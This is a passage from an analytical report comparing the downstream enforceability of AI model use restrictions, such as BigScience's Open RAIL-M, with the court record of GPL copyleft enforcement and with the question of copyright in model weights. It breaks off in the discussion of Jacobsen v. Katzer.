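# Whether AI use restrictions can be enforced downstream, judged by the record of copyleft

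## What copyleft and AI use restrictions ask of people downstream

Copyleft is a licence term that lets anyone copy and change a work, provided that those who distribute it pass on the same freedoms. They must usually also provide the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. Programmers have relied on copyleft since the 1980s. Some developers of artificial intelligence now release models with use restrictions, also called behavioural-use clauses, which ban everyone from using the model for listed purposes, such as surveillance or harassment, and require whoever passes the model on to pass on the ban too.

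Copyleft and AI use restrictions are both meant to bind people who receive a work after several rounds of copying and adaptation. Copyleft has been through decades of disputes, while use restrictions are only a few years old, so copyleft is the natural place to look for evidence on whether a safety-minded developer can hold downstream companies to its terms. How useful that evidence is depends on how similar the two obligations are.

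### Permission, promise and copyleft

Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, and a licence is the author's permission for others to do so. The right holds against everyone, so a person who copies the program without permission infringes copyright even if they have never heard of the author. A contract consists of promises and generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Software companies often put both into one document, and lawyers may then argue over whether a term limits the permission (a condition) or only records a promise (a covenant).

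The main copyleft licence is the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (1991), or GPL. Under section 5, recipients do not have to accept the licence, since they have not signed it, but nothing else gives them permission to change or distribute the program. A company that ships the program has therefore either accepted the terms or infringed the copyright. In *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance*, Moglen and Choudhary (2014) describe copyleft as "hacking" copyright law, which normally strengthens authors and publishers, to protect users. They list four freedoms the licence is meant to secure: to run the program for any purpose, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

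Suppose a company builds a home router around a GPL program. As long as the program stays inside the company, the company owes nobody anything. It can modify the program and run the result in its own offices for years without showing anyone the code, as the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* confirms. The duties begin when it sells the first router. From then on it must:

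- license the whole program, including its own changes, to everyone under the GPL at no charge;
- include the text of the licence;
- supply the complete corresponding source, which means the source code together with the scripts for building and installing it, either in the box or through a written offer that stays open for at least three years to any third party;
- add no further restrictions of its own.

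If the company fails to do this, its permission ends automatically and every router it ships after that infringes copyright. Its customers keep their licences, because each licence came directly from the original authors. Moglen and Choudhary call this automatic downstream licensing and regard it as central to how copyleft works. Only the copyright holders or their agents can sue, even though the terms protect the users.

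Other open-source licences are stricter or looser than the GPL. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) has weaker terms, meant for libraries that other programs use. The Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the duty to provide source code to software that people use over a network without receiving a copy. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices, so a company may use MIT code in a closed-source product.

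### Use restrictions and the chain they travel down

The best-known family of use restrictions is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that bars certain applications and requires everyone downstream to keep at least the same restrictions. The initiative compares this downstream requirement to copyleft. It began in 2019, is steered by volunteers from several universities, and wants these licences to become for AI what open software licences are for code.

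BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, wrote a widely copied licence called Open RAIL-M. It ends with a list of thirteen forbidden uses, including "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" and "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The last item forbids generating information for use in the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes", such as a prediction that a person will commit fraud or another crime.

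Paragraph 4(a) is the flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. Anyone who distributes the model, or something derived from it, must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever legal agreement governs it, and must notify later users. Under paragraph 5, they must also "require all of Your users" to comply. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that people downstream may choose any licence that includes the list of restrictions and the paragraph that enacts it. A company could therefore sell a modified model on closed commercial terms and still comply, whereas the GPL would not allow this for a program.

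Each developer chooses which uses to forbid, so the restrictions differ from licence to licence. When Stability AI and its academic partners adapted the BigScience text for the image generator Stable Diffusion, they dropped the ban on impersonating people without consent and the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) presents an online licence generator for developers with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones, and users' choices among the optional ones varied a good deal. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have their own lists, which overlap with BigScience's on harassment and defamation but use different wording. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports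 use policies on about a fifth of the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face repository.

AI use restrictions must pass through more parties than the terms in the router maker's case. A developer trains a model on a dataset, which produces a file of numerical parameters called weights. Someone else fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. An integrator, a company that builds other people's software or models into its own product, then puts the fine-tuned model into an application, and somebody uses it. The RAIL Initiative treats data, application, model and source code as separate things to license, and a restriction on one does not automatically cover the others. BigScience's licence covers the model and its derivatives but not the training data, and its use restrictions do not extend to the accompanying code.

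Within those limits, BigScience defined "derivative" and "distribution" broadly. A derivative includes a model trained on the original's output to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. Distribution includes offering the model as a hosted service, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to run a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuned model counts as a derivative, so the restrictions govern its use, and the company has to include them in its contract with customers.

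### A duty on distribution and a ban on conduct

The GPL does not restrict how anyone uses a program. Section 0 places running the program outside the licence's scope, and version 3 keeps this rule. *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*, as reprinted in a manufacturer's product manual, lets people run and modify covered works "that you do not convey, without conditions". The licence's obligation applies only when someone gives a copy to somebody else. BigScience's list of use restrictions applies as soon as anyone runs the model, and "use" includes fine-tuning and evaluating it. Paragraph 6 of the BigScience licence also forbids any use of the model's output that would contravene the licence, whereas the GNU Project's view is that copyright law generally gives a programmer no say over what users produce with a program.

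This greatly affects what outsiders can see. A copyleft breach happens when someone delivers something, so there is always a recipient, who holds the evidence. The buyer of a router can look for the licence text in the box, ask for the source, and try to build the program from what arrives. The written offer is open to any third party, so someone who never bought the router can also ask for the source. The two sides may disagree about whether the source is complete, but both can open the files in dispute.

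A user can break an AI use restriction without distributing anything. A firm that screens its employees with a restricted model, or an agency that scores asylum claims with one, does so on its own computers, and the people it scores may never learn that a model was used. McDuff and colleagues point out that the scanning tools companies use for open-source compliance can detect a licensed component but are less able to detect how it is used. Many of the restrictions also call for judgement. It is harder to establish whether a use "has the effect of discriminating" against a group than whether a source archive compiles.

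A RAIL, however, contains two duties, and only the ban on conduct is so hard to observe. The other is the flow-down clause, which requires distributors to pass the restrictions on, much like copyleft's duty on distribution. When a developer publishes a fine-tuned model, anybody can open the page and see whether the restrictions are still there. But the flow-down clause is only a means of getting users to follow the restrictions. Under copyleft, a recipient who gets the licence and the working source has received nearly everything the author wanted them to have, whereas the text of a use restriction can pass intact through five companies and protect no one if the last of them ignores it.

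Section 6 of the GPL relieves distributors of any duty to police the people they supply, whereas paragraph 5 of the BigScience licence makes each distributor responsible, at least on paper, for requiring its users to comply. In principle, every company in the chain therefore helps enforce the restrictions, but in practice this means looking into the conduct of its own paying customers.

### The rule against limits on purpose

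Many in the free-software movement would object to the comparison with copyleft, since the movement defines free software partly by the absence of use restrictions. The first freedom on its list, "freedom 0", is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Open Source Initiative's standard test for whether a licence counts as open source, has a similar rule. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and clause 6 forbids restricting use of the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The stated aim of clause 6 is to prevent licences from shutting out companies, but its wording also rules out a ban on use for surveillance. A note to clause 5 adds that a licence may remind users of export laws but may not incorporate them as terms. On that reading, an open-source licence could not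 include even the mildest item on BigScience's list, the ban on using the model unlawfully.

The RAIL Initiative accepts this and states in capital letters that its licences are not open source. In *Approval*, a message on the Open Source Initiative's review list, Piana (2023) answered a request to approve an unrelated "Restricted Artificial Intelligence License" by saying that its restrictions directly conflicted with clauses 5 and 6. The GPL also forbids distributors to add restrictions, so an integrator who combines somebody else's GPL code with use-restricted code in a single program cannot lawfully distribute the result under both sets of terms.

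In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, makes the fullest case against restricting what people may use software for. He raises practical objections, using a ban on torture as his test case. Licences are enforced through the state, so a state that tortures will ignore the ban, and its courts will dismiss any suit on grounds of national security. Stallman also doubts that copyright gives authors the power to control what private users do with a program. If it did, he argues, every author would add a favourite prohibition, and nobody could rely on a system built from hundreds of components without reading hundreds of lists. His moral objection is that the maker of a general tool should have no more power over its users than a pen maker has over what people write.

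The torture example is persuasive when applied to governments, but much less so when applied to a private company that sells to them, since an ordinary court can hear a suit against such a company without touching a state secret. The worry about proliferating lists of use restrictions looks better founded now than it may have when it concerned only software, because AI developers edit their lists so freely. The overlap in wording that McDuff and colleagues measured weakens this worry somewhat.

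Supporters of use restrictions want to prevent abuses that copyleft allows. The programmer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2019), observed that copyleft stops your neighbour from denying others the freedom to share your code but does not stop the neighbour from using the code to deny them other freedoms. Garrett expected copyleft's success to tempt people to try licences against those abuses too. The Free Software Foundation still opposes the idea. In April 2026 its licensing manager called Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, and urged people to use strong copyleft and entrust their copyrights to organisations with the means to enforce it. This opposition does not settle whether a court would uphold a use restriction, but developers who adopt one should not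 count on help from the foundation, a leading organisation in copyleft enforcement.

### Four parties and five premises

Suppose developer A releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without A's involvement. The licence forbids surveillance and has a flow-down clause like BigScience's. B downloads the model, fine-tunes it to pick out people in video, and publishes the result under the label "MIT", without A's restrictions. C, a manufacturer, reads the label and builds B's model into a camera system. A police force, D, buys the cameras and uses them to follow people through a city.

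B has plainly broken the flow-down clause, on a public web page. C has also passed the model on without the restrictions, but C never saw them and B had said there were none. D is doing what A wanted to prevent, in a control room where A will not see it.

If A had released a GPL program instead, B's new label would have changed nothing. According to the GNU Project, the GPL gives users no permission to attach other licences. C would have held a licence directly from A, on A's terms, and would have owed the source code to its customers, including D. D would therefore have benefited from A's terms and had a reason to complain if C ignored them. Under the surveillance ban, D stands to lose, and the people who benefit are those on the street, who have no copy of the model, have no dealings with any of the four, and probably do not know that A exists.

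Even when nobody removes the terms, it is unclear who could enforce them against whom. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagined that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a user of the improved version harasses someone online. He asked whether the victim or BigScience can sue the harasser, whether the company in the middle must sue, and whether BigScience can sue that company if it does not. Mitchell answered "I don't know" and asked for clearer drafting.

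Those who expect use restrictions to work downstream because copyleft did are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises:

1. Courts have held strangers to copyleft terms, including companies that never dealt with the author.
2. Most recipients comply with copyleft, or do so once someone challenges them.
3. People outside a company can find out that it is in breach.
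4. Someone has both the legal standing and the motive to act on a breach.
5. AI use restrictions resemble copyleft in all four of these respects.

If all five hold, a developer such as A can expect to enforce its restrictions against the companies that build on its model.

The first four premises are claims about the history of software that can be tested against court records, compliance surveys and enforcers' accounts. They also depend on one another. A judgment that binds companies like C does little for A if nobody discovers what is inside C's cameras, or if somebody does but the only person entitled to sue doesn't want to.

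Premise 5 applies the copyleft record to AI, and it could hold for some parties but not others. B must keep A's terms attached when it distributes, which anyone can check by visiting a web page, so the copyleft record is fairly direct evidence about that duty. D's duty to refrain from surveillance has no counterpart in the GPL. C falls somewhere between, since it distributes a product, as the router maker does, but A objects to the product's purpose. Even if premise 5 fails for D, others could restrain D by means unrelated to copyleft. A legislature could ban the practice outright, and a developer that kept its model on its own servers could cut the customer off.

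## How copyleft has fared in court

Judges in Germany and France have ruled against companies that shipped copyleft code without following its terms, even though they had signed nothing and had never dealt with the authors. In the United States most defendants have settled, so American judges have seldom had to interpret the GPL. Premise 1 therefore holds in the simplest case, where a copyright holder sues a company that left out the source code. Whether anyone else can sue is much less certain.

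### Companies that signed nothing

Harald Welte, a German programmer, helped write netfilter/iptables, the part of the Linux operating system that filters network traffic. Sitecom sold a wireless router that contained this code without providing the licence text or source code. Welte sued for copyright infringement, and in May 2004 the Munich Regional Court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Sitecom's German company from distributing the software unless it followed the GPL.

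The Munich judges treated the GPL as standard terms, like those a business offers to all its customers, and found that it met German law's requirements for such terms. They also accepted the clause that automatically ends a distributor's permission if the distributor violates the license.

Two years later, D-Link challenged the GPL's validity. It had sold a network storage device containing Linux code without meeting the licence's terms. When Welte complained, D-Link promised to stop but refused to pay his costs, arguing that the GPL was not binding and conflicted with competition law. The Frankfurt Regional Court ruled in September 2006 that if the licence were void, D-Link would have no right to use the code. It ordered D-Link to reimburse Welte for his legal fees, the device he had bought as evidence, and the work of analysing its software.

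Sitecom and D-Link were in roughly the same position as camera maker C in the surveillance example, because both sold products containing other people's code. Neither judgment came from a high court, and the Sitecom ruling was only provisional. But the reasoning does not depend on whether the defendant had read the licence, as a developer worried about integrators far downstream would want.

In a third German case the GPL protected the defendant. AVM, which makes the FRITZ!Box router, sued Cybits, whose parental-control product altered the router's built-in software. AVM claimed copyright in all of that software, although parts of it were under the GPL. Welte joined the case on Cybits' side. In November 2011 the Berlin Regional Court held that AVM could not use copyright to stop others from changing the GPL parts. AVM won only a narrower point under unfair-competition law, because the altered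 router displayed false information about its status.

### American defendants mostly settled

For years after programmers adopted the GPL, it was unclear whether courts would support open-source terms, according to FOSS Force (2025). In September 2007, the Software Freedom Law Center, a legal non-profit, filed the first American lawsuit to enforce the GPL. It sued Monsoon Multimedia over its Hava devices, which let people watch their home television from elsewhere. The devices contained BusyBox, a compact set of basic system tools found in many consumer electronics, and Monsoon had not provided a way to get its source code. The case ended about a month later, after Monsoon agreed to publish the code and appoint a compliance officer.

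In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, sued fourteen electronics vendors at once, also over BusyBox. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reported that thirteen of them had settled or were in productive settlement talks. The fourteenth, Westinghouse, sold high-definition televisions containing BusyBox and stopped defending itself. In 2010 a federal court in New York entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $90,000 in damages plus legal fees, stop distributing BusyBox, and give up the infringing televisions.

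The Westinghouse judgment is a weaker precedent than the size of the award suggests, because Westinghouse defaulted. The judge largely accepted the plaintiff's account of the facts, and nobody argued for the other side's reading of the licence. The judgment still shows that an American court will apply the ordinary penalties for copyright infringement to a breach of the GPL, including a higher award when the infringement is wilful.

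The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in the same New York court in December 2008. Cisco's Linksys division had sold routers containing the foundation's programs without supplying complete source code. In a May 2009 settlement, Cisco agreed to appoint a director to oversee Linksys's compliance, report regularly to the foundation, tell earlier customers about their rights, and pay an undisclosed sum. A judge deciding a copyright claim would normally have awarded only an injunction and damages, so the foundation may have obtained more by settling than it could have won at trial.

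### Copyright claims and contract claims

A plaintiff can treat a breach of the GPL as copyright infringement, breach of contract, or both. The choice affects which court hears the case, what the plaintiff has to prove, and how much money is at stake.

Artifex, an American company, lets anyone use its document-processing program Ghostscript free under a copyleft licence, and sells a commercial licence to companies that want to keep their own code closed. Hancom, a South Korean software firm, built Ghostscript into its office programs without buying a licence or releasing its source. Artifex sued in federal court in California for infringement and breach of contract. Hancom objected that it had never signed a contract. In April 2017 the judge let both claims proceed, noting that Hancom had allegedly used Ghostscript without a commercial licence while telling the public that it was using it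 under the GPL, the copyleft licence. A later ruling allowed Artifex to seek damages based on the price of the commercial licence. The parties then settled on confidential terms.

The French case over the same choice took more than a decade. Entr'Ouvert, a French software cooperative, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in once and use several online services. It offered Lasso under the GPL or a paid licence. The telecoms company Orange put Lasso into an online portal for the French state without complying with the GPL, and Entr'Ouvert sued for infringement in 2011. A Paris court ruled in 2019 that this was a contract dispute and that the infringement claim was inadmissible, and the appeal court agreed in 2021. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2022. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and ordered Orange to pay €500,000 for economic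 loss and €150,000 for moral damage.

Artifex and Entr'Ouvert both offered commercial licences, which gave the courts a market price they could use to calculate the loss. A volunteer who gives code away has no such price, and neither does an AI developer that gives its model away with a list of forbidden uses. An injunction would matter more to such a developer than damages.

### A claim that failed on proof of authorship

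Christoph Hellwig has written parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. VMware's ESXi, a product that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones, combined Linux code with VMware's own closed core. Hellwig, with the Conservancy's support, argued that the combination was a single work and that VMware therefore had to release all of it under the GPL. Companies and free-software lawyers have disputed for years whether such combinations must be released under the GPL, because many commercial products link closed code to GPL code.

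The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Hellwig's case against VMware in July 2016 without deciding whether VMware had violated Linux's licence. Thousands of people have contributed to Linux, and the court found that Hellwig had not shown precisely which code in VMware's ESXi was his and why copyright protected it. The Hamburg appeal court upheld the dismissal in February 2019. VMware nevertheless removed the Linux code from later versions of ESXi, but it never published the source code Hellwig wanted.

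A company that trained a model by itself should find it easier than Hellwig did to prove who made it. But if other people have since fine-tuned and merged the model several times, the company may struggle to show how much of its own work remains in the version it is suing over.

### Whether buyers can enforce the GPL

If only copyright holders can sue, a buyer who is denied the source code must find a programmer who wrote part of the product and is willing to sue. Two recent cases have tested whether a buyer can sue without a copyright holder.

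Sebastian Steck, a German developer, bought a FRITZ!Box and asked AVM for the source code of its LGPL libraries. The code he received lacked the scripts needed to compile and install it. Steck sued in Berlin in 2023 with the Conservancy's support, and AVM supplied the missing material during the proceedings. The court ordered AVM to pay Steck's legal costs but did not have to decide what rights a buyer has.

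The American case, *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, has gone much further. Vizio sells smart televisions that run Linux and other copyleft programs, and also earns money from advertising and from data about what its customers watch. *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk by the Conservancy's director of compliance, dates the first reports about the company to 2012. The Conservancy began buying Vizio televisions in 2018 and asked for the source code. According to heise's *TV Software*, a German news report, Vizio repeatedly sent code that was incomplete or would not compile. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* reports six failed submissions.

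The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio in a California state court in October 2021, as a buyer of its televisions. The Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that it wanted no financial compensation, only "specific performance", meaning an order that Vizio do what the contract requires and hand over the complete source code. According to the law firm Proskauer, the complaint also asked for a declaration covering televisions that Vizio had yet to make. It would require Vizio to supply the source code or put a written offer of it in the box.

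#### The preemption defence

The Conservancy's claim depends on treating the GPL as a contract between Vizio and the programmers, with buyers as third-party beneficiaries. These are people who did not make the contract but may be able to enforce it because it was meant to benefit them. Vizio's first defence was that this was a copyright claim. The federal Copyright Act overrides (preempts) state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright, so if Vizio was right, a buyer who held no copyright had no case.

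Vizio moved the suit to federal court on this ground. In May 2022 the federal judge sent it back, finding that the claim had an "extra element" that copyright does not cover. Copyright lets authors stop copying but does not entitle television buyers to source code, so the promise to deliver the code is an extra element. Vizio repeated the argument in state court and lost again when Judge Sandy Leal denied its motion for summary judgment on 29 December 2023. The following March, Leal ruled in Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024) that the preemption defence had no merit.

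#### The right to sue

The March 2024 order denied the Conservancy's request for a ruling that Vizio owed it the source code, and left open whether a buyer could sue under the GPL. Heise therefore overstated the 2023 decisions when it reported that they had established a right for buyers to enforce the licences.

Under California law, an outsider can sue on a contract as a third-party beneficiary only if the outsider benefits from the contract, giving that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and allowing the suit fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the case that set out this test, California's highest court held that an employee could not sue the payroll company her employer had hired. Although she had an interest in correct wages, the employer and the payroll company would not have expected her to sue.

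Vizio did not dispute the first two parts. On the third, it cited the Free Software Foundation's FAQ, which advised readers to report violations to copyright holders because only they, or anyone they had assigned the copyright to, could enforce the licence. It also cited a 2012 remark by the Conservancy's Bradley Kuhn, who had named copyright holders as the parties able to enforce the GPL. The Conservancy replied that the GPL itself promises source code to recipients, that its meaning should be the same for every licensee whether or not they had read the commentary, and that the commentary appeared long after the licences.

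Judge Leal found that Vizio's evidence was enough to require a trial, writing that the licences' wording was "not so certain as to preclude other interpretations". The Free Software Foundation later objected to Vizio's use of its FAQ answers and revised the relevant entry, as it announced in *FSF to be deposed in SFC v Vizio, updates relevant FAQ entry*. A revision made during the lawsuit may be weak evidence of what companies expected years earlier.

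Under the GPL, a written offer of the source code is enough. The Conservancy's motion also had not established that Vizio failed to enclose such an offer, or that it refused the code to someone who had accepted one. The judge therefore could not have decided the whole question of duty even if the buyer's right to sue had been clear.

#### The December 2025 rulings

By 2025 the Conservancy was also arguing that Vizio had made a contract with it directly. A menu on the television offered the source code on request, and one of the Conservancy's staff had asked for it through customer support. If that exchange formed a contract, the court would not need to decide who the GPL's third-party beneficiaries were. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) announced on 4 December that Leal was inclined to accept this argument. The tentative ruling rejected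 the third-party arguments, mainly on procedural grounds. Californian judges issue tentative rulings to focus the lawyers' arguments at a hearing, and can change their minds afterwards.

On 23 December the judge decided a separate motion from Vizio. Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) held that version 2 of the GPL and version 2.1 of the LGPL do not require a manufacturer to provide whatever a buyer needs to reinstall modified software on the same television and keep the television working properly. Vizio had to make the source available so that people could obtain it, change it and use it in other applications. The licences' reference to "scripts used to control compilation and installation" did not oblige the company to let people reinstall the modified software on its own device.

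Leal relied mainly on the text, reasoning that the drafters could easily have written in a right of reinstallation if they had wanted one, and that Californian courts are reluctant to read unstated terms into a contract. Vizio had also pointed out that version 3 of the GPL contains an express installation requirement for some products. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts, makes the same comparison and concludes that the ruling may allow manufacturers to keep devices locked under version 2.

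The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that it had never claimed a right to a television that kept working after modification. Its supporters can fairly say that Vizio phrased the question that the judge decided. But in a written answer during the lawsuit, the Conservancy had asked for files that would let a person of ordinary skill install the program on the same device "such that all features of the original program are retained". The judge found that this request could reasonably include the duty Vizio disputed. Heise noted that if a manufacturer locks its device, buyers may have no way to test whether the published source is the code the device runs.

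The same reasoning would apply to AI use restrictions. If a developer banned "surveillance" and expected a judge to extend the ban to a related practice, such as counting the people who enter a shop, the developer would face the objection that it could have listed that practice and did not.

#### The trial

The trial was due to begin on 12 January 2026. The Conservancy's *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) describes how the court removed the trial from its calendar about an hour before a pre-trial hearing, then postponed the replacement hearing too. According to heise, another trial before the same judge had overrun.

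On 17 February 2026 Leal ruled that both of the Conservancy's main arguments needed a trial. According to Baker Botts, the buyer's right to enforce the GPL was unsettled and depended partly on disputed evidence about the licence's intent. Whether there was a direct contract, which the judge had been inclined to recognise in December, now depended on disputed facts about who had asked for the source code and when. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have difficulty showing financial harm even if it proves a breach, though the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

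PPC Land gave the new trial date as 10 August 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the trial opened then. An early September copy of the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the suit as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", but the organisation had last updated the page in February. According to Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software Heads To Trial*, the Conservancy expected a ruling three to six months after the trial ended, so even a trial that started on time might not have produced a decision by December. The last confirmed information is from February, when the buyer's right to sue was still undecided.

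A victory for the Conservancy would help AI developers less than it would help television owners. In the surveillance example, the buyer, D, would not sue to enforce a ban on its own conduct. The people on the street would have to sue instead, and persuade a court that the developer and its licensees expected strangers to do so. The Conservancy has spent years arguing that point for people who at least own the product. A developer could reduce the doubt by stating in the licence who may enforce it, and by not publishing advice that contradicts it.

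### The outcomes side by side

The table sorts the cases by how they ended. It lists the VMware case under procedure or proof because the court dismissed it without deciding what the GPL required.

| Outcome | Case | Subject of the claim | Court | Result or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | Welte v. Sitecom | Router sold without licence text or source | Munich, 2004 | Preliminary injunction against distribution in breach of the GPL |
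| Decided on the merits | Welte v. D-Link | Storage device sold in breach of the GPL | Frankfurt, 2006 | D-Link reimburses Welte's costs |
| Decided on the merits | AVM v. Cybits | Changes to router software containing GPL code | Berlin, 2011 | AVM cannot block changes to the GPL parts; it wins a limited order on unfair competition |
| Decided on the merits | Entr'Ouvert v. Orange | GPL library used in a state portal | Paris, 2024 | €650,000 in damages |
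| Default | BusyBox suit, Westinghouse | Televisions sold without source | New York, 2010 | $90,000, legal fees, injunction, surrender of televisions |
| Settled | BusyBox suit, Monsoon | Video devices sold without source | United States, 2007 | Source published, compliance officer appointed |
| Settled or in talks | BusyBox suit, 13 other vendors | Electronics sold in breach of the GPL | New York, from 2009 | Agreed terms, where talks succeeded |
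| Settled | Free Software Foundation v. Cisco | Routers sold without complete source | New York, 2009 | Compliance director, reports, payment |
| Settled | Artifex v. Hancom | Ghostscript built into closed office software | California, 2017 | Confidential |
| Ended after the defendant complied | Steck v. AVM | Missing build and installation scripts | Berlin, filed 2023 | Scripts supplied, AVM pays legal costs |
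| Dismissed on procedure or proof | Hellwig v. VMware | Linux code combined with a closed core | Hamburg, 2016 and 2019 | No remedy; VMware later removes the code |
| Undecided at last report | Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio | Televisions sold without complete source | California, filed 2021 | Buyer's right to sue sent to trial |

These cases involve 23 companies accused of breaking a copyleft licence. Only three, Sitecom, D-Link and Orange, argued the merits and lost. Most of the others settled or complied. That is good for people who want source code, but it is little evidence of how a judge would have ruled. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because publishing some code costs less than paying lawyers.

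Complying with an AI use restriction could affect a business very differently from complying with copyleft. Monsoon could publish its source code and keep selling the same devices, but if C's cameras are made to track people through a city, C cannot obey a surveillance ban and keep the product. C would have more reason to fight, and a court might then have to answer questions that copyleft defendants usually avoided by settling.

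Plaintiffs also choose which cases to bring, and sensible ones start with a clear breach and a copyright they can prove. A television sold without source code is a much easier case than a product that mixes Linux with a closed core. When Hellwig brought the harder kind, his case failed before the court reached the main question. The list also leaves out disputes that ended privately, including many of the claims the Linux developer Patrick McHardy made against companies in Germany. The number of wins among published cases therefore poorly predicts how a developer would fare with a disputed use restriction, where the parties would probably first argue over whether the ban covered the conduct.

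Copyright's usual remedies suit use restrictions better than they suit copyleft in one respect. No decided case has forced a company to release its source code, the remedy copyleft's supporters most want. Courts that found a breach ordered companies to stop distributing or to pay. An AI developer that learned of C's cameras would want the first of these remedies, an order to stop selling them, and would not need anything from C's files.

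Nearly all the claims concerned missing source code, incomplete scripts or missing notices. No plaintiff asked a court to stop a company from using a GPL program for a forbidden purpose, because the GPL doesn't prohibit any particular use. The closest precedents for a ban on conduct involve other licences, and they are the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and disputes over terms that forbid commercial use.

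## Whether a use restriction binds someone who never agreed to it

Sitecom and D-Link lost because they needed permission to copy the software and only the GPL gave it to them. An AI developer can make the same argument against a company it has never dealt with, but only if copyright protects the model. Otherwise the developer has to rely on contract, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it.

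Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that most AI terms are of doubtful legal force under American law. They conclude that copyright probably does not protect model weights, that contracts will not bind people who got a model from somebody else, and that copyright law may override even the contracts a developer did make. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks are little help, since an open-weight developer has already given everyone the whole file. They think narrow bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than bans on building competing models, though no developer had gone to court to enforce either kind when they wrote.

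### Copyright in model weights

American copyright protects original expression by a human author. A model's developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the weights, adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions.

Henderson and Lemley compare training a model to prompting one, as described in the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on works made with AI. The Office likens a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. The person says what the picture should show, but the machine determines how those instructions are carried out, so the person is not the picture's author. Training data steers a model in a similarly general way, and the developer doesn't choose the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley add that copyright excludes any "process" or "method of operation", and that a set of weights may be just a formula for turning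 inputs into outputs.

A developer could reply that American courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, since the 1980s, even though few people can read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, just as a software pirate copies a whole program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

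Photography may be a better comparison for the developer. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, clothes and lighting, even though a camera made the image. Choosing a model's training data and which answers to reward is a little like arranging a portrait. The comparison works best for a small model trained on hand-picked examples, and poorly for one trained on much of the public web.

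A developer might also claim copyright in its training data as a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated filtering of web pages is creative enough, and that a model is similar enough to its dataset to count as a derivative of it. The argument could also hurt the developer, because it would support authors who are suing AI companies on the claim that models contain copies of their work. The short program that runs the weights probably has copyright protection, but a user can easily replace it with another.

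Chae and colleagues also think copyright is unlikely to cover model weights, and note that no precedent settles the question. An AI developer would therefore first have to prove that copyright covers its weights, which a GPL plaintiff doesn't have to do for software because copyright clearly covers it.

### Conditions and covenants

Even if copyright protects the weights, the developer still has to show that the use restriction limits the permission to copy, so that breaking it is infringement. Two American cases set out the test.

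Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published free software for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated these duties as mere promises and refused a preliminary injunction. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them, and under California contract law that phrase normally creates a condition. The judges also accepted that people who give their work away can have an economic interest in the licence terms. When the case went back, the trial judge again refused the injunction because Jacobsen had not proved harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and paid $100,000.

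BigScience's licence uses the same phrase. Paragraph 4 lets people copy and distribute the model "provided that" they meet a list of conditions, and the flow-down clause is first on the list.

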